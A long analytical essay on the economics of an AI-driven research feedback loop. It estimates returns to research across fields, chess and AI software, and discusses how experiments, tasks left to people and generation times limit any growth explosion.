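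Firms might also do more research because their whole field is doing well. The three economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter the cost of research for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects. They found that the gains from learning clearly outweighed the losses to rivals. Research returned about 21 percent to the firm that paid for it and 55 percent to society. Bloom and Van Reenen's 2019 update with Brian Lucking, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, estimated that the social return was about four times the private return and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

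Estimates in the wider literature are smaller. Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Luong (2018), in *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, collected 983 spillover estimates from 60 studies of firms, industries and countries. In the median estimates, productivity rises by 0.7 percent when others do 10 percent more research, and by 0.6 percent when a firm or country does 10 percent more of its own. After adjusting for publication bias, they found that spillovers were smaller than most earlier reviews had reported and, on average, no larger than the effect of a firm's or country's own research. Only 30 to 55 percent of the evidence came from samples large enough to detect the effects reliably.

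Even these lower estimates are compatible with a social return of up to about twice the private return. If every firm does 10 percent more research, and each gains as much from the others' extra research as from its own, each gains twice what it would by acting alone.

Some of the measured gains do not involve learning. Ugur and colleagues separate out "rent spillovers", which arise when a supplier improves a product by more than it raises the price. A hospital that buys a better scanner at the old price becomes more productive without learning anything from the manufacturer's research. These gains strengthen the economic loop by raising output, but they don't necessarily make the next discovery easier.

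A high social return does not imply explosive growth. Suppose a country spends 3 percent of its GDP on research and r is 0.32. If it permanently does 1 percent more research than it otherwise would have, it spends an extra 0.03 percent of GDP a year. In the long run, technology and output are 0.32 percent higher, so the yearly gain is more than ten times the yearly cost, yet growth returns to its old rate. The social return measures what a bit more research is worth today, not whether research will stay productive enough for an explosion as technology doubles again and again.

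One also cannot add spillovers between firms to the economy-wide r of 0.32, because TFP covers the whole economy and the estimate already includes whatever firms learned from one another. Spillovers do matter in estimates for a single industry. The r of 5 for chips includes help from other fields but leaves out the help that better chips gave to everyone else.

### From one field to another

Ernest Liu and Song Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, used patent citations to map how research fields help one another. If 30 percent of the citations in medical-device patents go to electronics, then electronics has a weight of 0.3 in medical-device research. Progress in a field that many others cite spreads to those fields and, through them, to others. Liu and Ma use the map to work out how a country should divide its researchers among fields. Almeida and colleagues quote Liu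 and Ma's estimate that poor allocation of research has lowered annual growth by about 0.68 percentage points since the 2000s.

Better allocation could therefore speed up growth noticeably, but we cannot use Liu and Ma's model to determine whether growth would explode. The model has a fixed number of researchers, and each field's weights are shares of its citations, which always add up to 1. When technology doubles in every field, the extra help that each field receives exactly offsets the added difficulty of its own research, so growth stays constant, as in Romer's model. Citation shares show where a field's help comes from, but they don't measure how strong spillovers are, because the shares would be the same if all spillovers were twice as strong.

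Other evidence confirms that these links exist but is little help in estimating their strength. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) cites a finding that innovation in the fields a technology draws on explains 14 percent of the variation in that technology's own innovation. That figure does not measure how much research in one field would speed up if technology doubled in another.

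A model by Almeida and colleagues shows how much depends on this missing number. It has two fields, AI and everything else, and progress in each multiplies the effective number of researchers in the other. With a constant number of human researchers, growth explodes if the r of one field times the r of the other is above 1. Almeida and colleagues tried two sets of values:

- From studies of patents, they took a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.2 for general technology and 0.14 for AI. The product of the two r's is 0.36, so growth does not explode.
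- From Bloom and colleagues, they took a β of 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, based on chips, and combined these with a λ of 0.8. The product is 0.52, again too low.

They conclude that an explosion would need an unlikely combination of values. But the conclusion reverses if λ in the first set is 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, because the product rises to 1.43. It also reverses if the second set uses the values of r that Bloom and colleagues' data imply, 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips, whose product is 1.6.

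These higher products do not make an explosion likely, because the model makes the very strong assumption that doubling technology in one field always doubles effective research in the other. Chip density has doubled about 22 times since 1971, so under this assumption it would have multiplied the effective number of biologists, chemists and engineers in the world by about four million. If doubling AI technology raised effective research elsewhere by only 41 percent, the product of 1.6 would fall to 0.8, and growth would not explode. Davidson and colleagues' condition for several linked sectors also depends on how strong these spillovers are.

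### How AI might change spillovers

All these estimates come from a world in which people read, remember and pass on what others have discovered. AI could make this easier, and internet access is a precedent. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* cites a study in which knowledge spillovers in Europe reached no further than 300 kilometres from where an invention was made. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) cites another, in which firms' adoption of basic internet access increased patent citations between distant places.

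Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, argue that AI could also weaken spillovers. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and researchers combine what remains into new ideas. They discover less when they have too little knowledge to combine or so much that it overwhelms them. Faster progress in AI helps overwhelmed researchers by filtering out more. But if researchers already have slightly less knowledge than the ideal amount, it can remove some they would still have used, so each of them discovers less. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap".

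Their example is a pattern of grooves that engineers developed for space shuttle runways. Highway builders later adopted it to give tyres a better grip on wet roads. An AI tool that summarises research for highway engineers might have discarded a report on runways as irrelevant. Mi and colleagues think this is a particular risk in companies, where AI tools are often specialised or closed to outsiders.

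Loss through filtering is plausible, but the paper has no data on how often it happens. The trap is also milder than its name suggests, because faster AI progress still raises long-run growth in the model, even inside the trap, though society has to put more people into research. The model also assumes that only people can have new ideas. AI systems now produce original results themselves, and these systems need not rely on summaries short enough for a person to read. Filtering also leaves the original report intact, so a later search can still find it. An AI that has read both literatures might notice the runway grooves sooner than a highway engineer would.

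AI researchers can also share results more easily than people. A person who learns a new technique has to teach it to colleagues one at a time, whereas a company can give an AI system's results to all its other copies at once, or train the next model on them. This advantage is greatest within a single company. Competing companies have good reasons to keep discoveries secret, so spillovers between them could weaken even as those within each company grow stronger. Copies that work from the same summary would miss the same things, which further limits the benefit of running many AI researchers in parallel.

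Better sharing of knowledge might raise research productivity only once, or it might change how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive by giving them access to all existing knowledge, and β stays at 3.1. Growth doubles at first, but returns to its old rate once technology is 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. To make an explosion possible, AI would have to lower β or raise λ. Even if research were fully automated, λ were 1 and machines did a third of the tasks in goods production, β would have to fall by more than half, to below 1.5.

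## AI software: does progress outrun the effort behind it?

AI companies can improve their models without buying more chips, by finding algorithms that do the same work with less computing. If AI does this research, it can keep improving itself without waiting for new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

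The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much computing. The threshold for r is then roughly 1, because each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and λ = 1, each doubling speeds up progress by 26 percent when r is 1.5 and slows it by 21 percent when r is 0.75.

Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. That would speed up progress at first even if r is below 1.

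Researchers estimate r using data from years when people did the research. As with chips, the simplest method is to divide the growth of the technology, measured here by algorithmic efficiency, by the growth of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is 92 percent a year with continuous compounding. The number of people publishing on the subject grew by about 64 percent a year, so r is about 1.45.

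### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress by its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and converted rating points into efficiency by treating a 99-point gain as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where contributors try out changes. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

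But dividing one average growth rate by the other works only if growth is steady. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole ideas production function to 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r only 0.83. With these values, rising difficulty slows progress by about 26 percent a year, and the growing number of tests makes up for only 9 percent. Simple division leaves out this slowdown, so it makes ideas look easier to find than they are.

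The standard error is 0.15, so the chess data do not rule out an r of 1. They also measure the returns to testing, not to researchers. If AI systems proposed twice as many changes to Stockfish, the same computers could not test twice as many.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only how much efficiency had improved over a long period. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field, started with a very wide range of possible values for r, and used this single observation to narrow it. The median estimates run from 1.08 for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints, to 3.54 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

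Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision and every six years in linear programming. Their estimates of r are still fairly similar because the number of researchers grew much faster in computer vision. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a high r unless we know how fast research input grew.

All these estimates depend on how widely one defines the field. Few people worked on deep learning for computer vision in 2012, so their number grew very quickly. Counting everyone in computer vision would give slower growth in research input and a higher r.

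It is also hard to show that the measured input causes the progress. The chess data give some evidence that it does. When Erdil and colleagues applied a similar test to Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, they estimated r at about 0.25 but could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research input had no effect on TFP.

### Language models

For language models, the natural measure of research input is the staff of AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several estimates of r. In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They also report that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimate a range of 1 to 4 from the doubling times of several kinds of software. Davidson and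 Thomas Houlden later used 1.2, based on computer vision.

Tadepalli's own estimate gives more weight to the cost of running a model than to the cost of training it, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The main evidence is the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli combines this with three lower estimates based on training to get a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07.

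In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count computing power as a research input alongside staff. They assume that efficiency and total research input have both roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1.

| Software | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
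| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
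| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – |

Most central estimates are above 1, and all are far above the estimate of 0.32 for the whole economy. But most of their ranges include values below 1, and the estimates are not independent, since several rely on computer vision.

### Did the progress come from researchers or from computing?

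AI companies' computing power grew along with their staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. Much of the progress may therefore have come from experiments that earlier researchers lacked the computing power to run. Additional AI researchers could not run more of these experiments without more chips.

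The table shows how r changes with the measure of research input and with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates of that growth. The middle column assumes that research input grows 2.4-fold a year, as staff does, and the last column assumes that it triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing |
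|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (training, earlier estimate) | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all AI software) | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all AI software) | 2.68 | 2.10 |

Including computing lowers r by about a fifth, because computing grew only somewhat faster than staff, but it has a larger effect on the threshold that r has to exceed. If researchers and experiments are equally important and σ is 1, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiments raises research input by only 41 percent, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If σ is 0.5, as in the earlier example of designing and running experiments, even unlimited AI researchers could at most double research input.

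Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a company can test an idea with half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests and the threshold falls back to 1. This argument holds if small experiments show what will help a large model, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models about as large as their chips can train. In that case, a more efficient algorithm would lead to one larger experiment instead of two experiments.

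In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing replace each other, using changes in their relative price. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 if computing's share of companies' spending rises when computing gets cheaper, and below 1 if that share falls. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

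Cunningham and colleagues call this result inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. An experiment that uses a fixed amount of computing has become cheaper. One at the scale of leading models has become more expensive, because the computing used to train them has grown four- to fivefold a year. Companies have meanwhile spent more on computing. If experiments can stay small, companies bought more of something that got cheaper, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. If experiments have to grow, companies spent more on something that got more expensive, which suggests that researchers cannot do without it.

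Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

Another problem is that much of the past progress in software may depend on having more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that the innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year. If progress on fixed chips were limited to gains of this kind, r would be around 0.1.

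That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds of improvements. Past gains therefore do not show how many of those improvements remain to be found.

### How much better AI speeds up research today

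Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is when people still do much of the research. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r = 1, progress accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research input, which requires an increase of about 15 percent per point.

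The paper compares this with reports from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so a doubling of efficiency raises research input by about 48 percent. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above roughly 1.8.

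Cunningham and colleagues note that the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Making engineers faster also does not speed up the experiments they wait for. However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements in AI may have added more per point than earlier ones. The calculation suggests that the loop was not strong enough to sustain acceleration over that period, but it could become so as AI takes over more of the work.

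### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The simplest model of self-improvement treats more AI researchers and better ones as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this would allow enough first-year computer science students to replace a leading AI researcher. In Tadepalli's own model, efficiency is the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. With a fixed number of people and chips, and σ below 1, a growth explosion in AI technology requires two conditions:

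efficiency returns: λ × η ÷ β > 1

capability returns: λ × μ ÷ [(1 − σ) × β] > 1

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, its efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. If AI becomes more efficient but takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks left to people hold back research. If it takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

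Aghion and colleagues found that any fixed set of tasks left to people eventually limits growth when σ is below 1. In Tadepalli's model, people also keep some tasks forever, but growth can still explode because the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero fast enough.

The efficiency returns are the r of 1.07 from the table. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45 (range 0.60 to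 8.22).

Tadepalli then drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates differ. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of draws. No draws produced an explosion when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, compared with 85 percent when it was in the fastest fifth.

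The capability estimate may be too high. METR's tasks are software and research problems of known length, but Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length. Some short tasks, such as deciding which of two projects to pursue, may be harder for AI than much longer programming jobs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so even the 49 percent estimate is based on the assumption that experiments do not hold back AI researchers.

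### The time each generation takes

In the models so far, a better algorithm speeds up research at once. In practice, a company may first have to train and test a new model, which can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". AI can become infinitely capable in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

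Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply AI's capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, capability is 1,024 times its starting level. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. Now suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. Infinitely many generations then fit into a year, so capability becomes infinite even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

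Ord finds that growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite even in a model with no delay, for example if progress per year equals A × log A. The ideas production function excludes this case when AI does all the research, because the function's exponents are constant. An estimate of r above 1 therefore implies a blow-up date only if the function still holds as technology rises without limit.

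Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs and experiments, and so reduce the generation time. Ord expects accelerating growth to end when companies cannot reduce the generation time any further.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also includes a delay, and asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to larger or smaller improvements later on. The answer depends on a reproduction number:

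reproduction number = χ × a ÷ rise in difficulty

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and the other steps needed to produce the next model. "Rise in difficulty" is how much harder the same improvement makes further research. If the reproduction number is above 1, the effects of improvements grow from one generation to the next. In the simplest model of self-improvement, none of the gain is lost (χ = 1), a equals λ and the rise in difficulty equals β, so the reproduction number is r.

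The delay limits how fast these effects can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers and chips the company has.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Researchers who estimate r from one company's staff may therefore miss part of the feedback loop, or credit the company with ideas that came from elsewhere.

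### The recent fall in pretraining loss

A company first trains a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a common measure for AI companies.

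*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

We would expect such a jump if AI had begun to speed up AI research substantially, but it could happen at any r. With λ = 1, seven times as much research input immediately makes technology grow seven times as fast, whether β is 0.5 or 2. The value of β matters only as technology advances. If research input then stays constant, quadrupling efficiency halves the growth rate when β is 0.5 and cuts it to a sixteenth when β is 2. Estimating r from the new trend would require following it through several doublings of efficiency and knowing how research input changed.

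Research input has probably changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this greatly increased research input, r could be below 1 even if progress were very fast. If AI still did only a small part of the research, the same progress would suggest a higher r.

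Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data, even if its algorithms stay the same. A pseudonymous LessWrong commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that such scaling explains much of the jump. In the commenter's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem. It could then apply two years of human research at once and use computing capacity it had not been able to exploit before. The jump would then be a one-off, and loss should soon fall more slowly again. The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

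Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR sees the break in OpenAI's loss but not in two capability indices, one of them the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the improvement in pretraining.

Loss can also miss progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three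 of four capability measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3.

We therefore cannot tell from the published loss record whether r is above or below 1. To find out, we would need OpenAI to publish how much computing it used to train each model, so that others could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. OpenAI would also have to show how its research staff, computing for experiments and use of AI researchers grew over the same years.

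## Adding AI researchers: tasks left to people and limits on parallel work

Doubling the number of AI researchers does not necessarily double research input, because research also requires experiments, trials and equipment. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can do and how many AI researchers can usefully work at the same time.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks that people or machines carry out. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and the elasticity of substitution, σ.

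In the earlier example, research was half designing experiments and half running them, and a hundredfold gain in design slightly less than doubled research output at σ = 0.5. If a project used to take a year, with six months for each half, design now takes less than two days, but the experiments still take six months. At σ = 0.5, the two halves combine in exactly this way, as a harmonic mean:

speed-up = 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1) = 1.98

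This calculation leaves the division of effort unchanged. The laboratory can do better if it moves money from design to experiments. At σ = 0.5, Jones's formula for the best division is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ √g)²

Here s is the improved tasks' original share of the budget, and g is how many times more productive they become. With s = 0.5 and g = 100, research goes 3.3 times as fast. The laboratory cuts design to 9 percent of its budget and spends 82 percent more on experiments. If design became infinitely productive, research would go 4 times as fast. The higher figure therefore applies to research where money can quickly buy more experiments, and the near-twofold figure to research where it cannot, such as a drug trial that is short of patients.

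Jones applies the formula to actual spending. In rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes to people and one third to everything else. If that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But it includes buildings, materials and telescopes, which AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of these non-labour tasks, research would go at most 1.44 times as fast.

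Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula with σ = 0.5 and his assumption that people currently do half of all research tasks. The columns show how productive research machines become compared with today.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Same productivity | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
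| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

To speed research up tenfold, machines have to take over more than half of people's tasks, however well they do them. Machines that do 80 percent of the tasks at ten times today's productivity speed research up more than machines that do 50 percent perfectly.

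These are the initial speed-ups when AI improves, and they fade as ideas get harder to find unless AI keeps improving or taking over tasks. Jones points out that even a modest speed-up would matter if it lasted. With productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years instead of 15-fold.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones takes his value for σ from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They inferred it from how a research team's results vary with the strength of its members, in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study covered only human teams, and a weak co-author may hold back a paper more, or less, than a slow experiment holds back a fast AI.

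Jones (2026) gives a less formal argument in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Statistical software takes seconds to run a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to advance ten times as fast as before. Microscopes and telescopes far outperform the human eye, but biologists and astronomers still struggle with basic questions.

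How much we can infer about σ from this depends on the improved task's initial share of research budgets. Suppose software made statistical calculations a million times faster. If those calculations had taken up 30 percent of budgets, progress would have sped up 63-fold at σ = 1 but only twofold at σ = 0.5, and economists would surely have noticed the difference. If they had taken up 5 percent, progress would have sped up by a factor of 2.0 at σ = 1 and 1.1 at σ = 0.5, which would be hard to tell apart.

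Bottlenecks also make errors more damaging. Jones notes that an AI that gets 98 percent of its answers right does very well in an exam, but a rocket with 2 percent of its parts broken does not fly. If a project has 50 steps that must all be right, and AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, only about 36 percent of projects succeed. Someone has to check the steps, so automation can create work for people as well as remove it.

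### Computing as a share of research

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much AI research depends on machines, using 136 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's improvement over earlier models with the computing power it used and its researchers' skill, estimated from publication records. Progress was about 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster with 1 percent more computing power, and about 0.3 percent faster with 1 percent more skill.

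If companies spend their money efficiently, these numbers mean that computing should take up roughly a third of the budget. Across all their estimates, the share runs from 29 to 44 percent. Equipment takes up only 3 to 20 percent of research spending in American university science and engineering, depending on the field. (Jones's figure of one third for research in general is higher because it also counts buildings and materials.)

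A larger role for machines raises long-run growth because machines can multiply faster than people. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, in the present notation, is:

growth rate of A = (k + l) ÷ (β − k) × population growth

Here k and l are the exponents on machines and people in the ideas production function, and together they make up λ. Besiroglu and colleagues set l to 0.4 and β to 0.5. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and machines account for 10 percent of research spending, technology grows by about 1 percent a year. At the shares they estimated from their pooled data, it grows by 2.1 to 2.4 percent. US productivity grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year between 1948 and 2021, so they conclude that growth could nearly double if all research came to resemble deep learning.

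In this formula, growth rises without limit as k approaches β, and explodes once k exceeds β. With their values, the explosion happens once machines take up more than 56 percent of research spending. Besiroglu and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

The near-doubling depends heavily on their other assumptions, that ideas are only moderately hard to find and that machines become more important without people becoming any less so. If instead λ stays at 1, β is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues' data imply, and machines' share rises from 10 to 37 percent at people's expense, long-run growth increases by only a tenth.

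The measured return to computing may also be too high. A larger training run can make a model more accurate without any new discovery, yet this appears as progress in the data.

The formula assumes σ = 1, which means that plentiful machines can make up for scarce people. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption and estimated σ to be close to 1. That conflicts with Jones's value of 0.5, but the two values come from different kinds of work. A computer-vision team can often choose between a cleverer design and a larger training run, but a cancer researcher has to put even a cleverer hypothesis through a clinical trial.

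### Mathematics, medicine and publication counts

Jones expects very capable AI to speed up research enormously in fields where almost all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Recent results in mathematics fit this. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof also settled two other central conjectures of analysis. By the next day the proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no part of the work had to wait for a laboratory.

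Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can repeat almost every stage of software development, including testing, thousands of times without doing anything physical. Testing a drug or a chip, by contrast, requires physical processes.

The best-known example from biology is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024. A drug developer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes other delays that have little to do with thinking. A biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and faster reading by a model does not make cells grow faster.

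Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three years for analysis and design and seven for trials. If AI did the analysis and design instantly, development would take seven years, which is about 1.4 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If twice as many of the drugs that enter trials worked, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines. This gain is limited by how well AI can predict what a drug will do in the human body.

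Some studies measure AI's effect on scientists' output. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, review several of them:

- Hao and colleagues compared papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent.
- Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.
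- In pharmaceutical research, AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and for firms with enough expertise to recognise false leads.

Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and AI makes results easier to write up as well as to find, so the threefold difference in papers does not mean that science advances three times as fast. The narrower range of topics suggests that scientists with the same tools may choose the same problems, which would lower λ. AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect, perhaps because it supplied information where it had been missing.

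### How much AI research AI already does

AI research is the field that matters most for self-improvement, and most of it happens on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Engineering is well on the way to automation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

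Measuring AI's effect on research by the amount of code written overstates it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues that when code becomes easier to produce, teams write more of it to test more ideas, but find good ideas about as often as before. If researchers spent half their time on other work that they could not speed up, research would be less than twice as fast even if they produced several times as much code.

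Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a broader measure, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used this scale in August 2026 and found that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

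If we treat the 26 percent as fully automated, the 25 percent row of the table above gives a speed-up of 2.5 for machines ten times as productive as before, and of 4 at most. This estimate is rough. It leaves out the time people still spend supervising the tasks that Claude leads, which makes it too high, and the faster work on the many tasks where Claude collaborates, which makes it too low. Supervision could become the main constraint. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

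Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey at Anthropic and considered it weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

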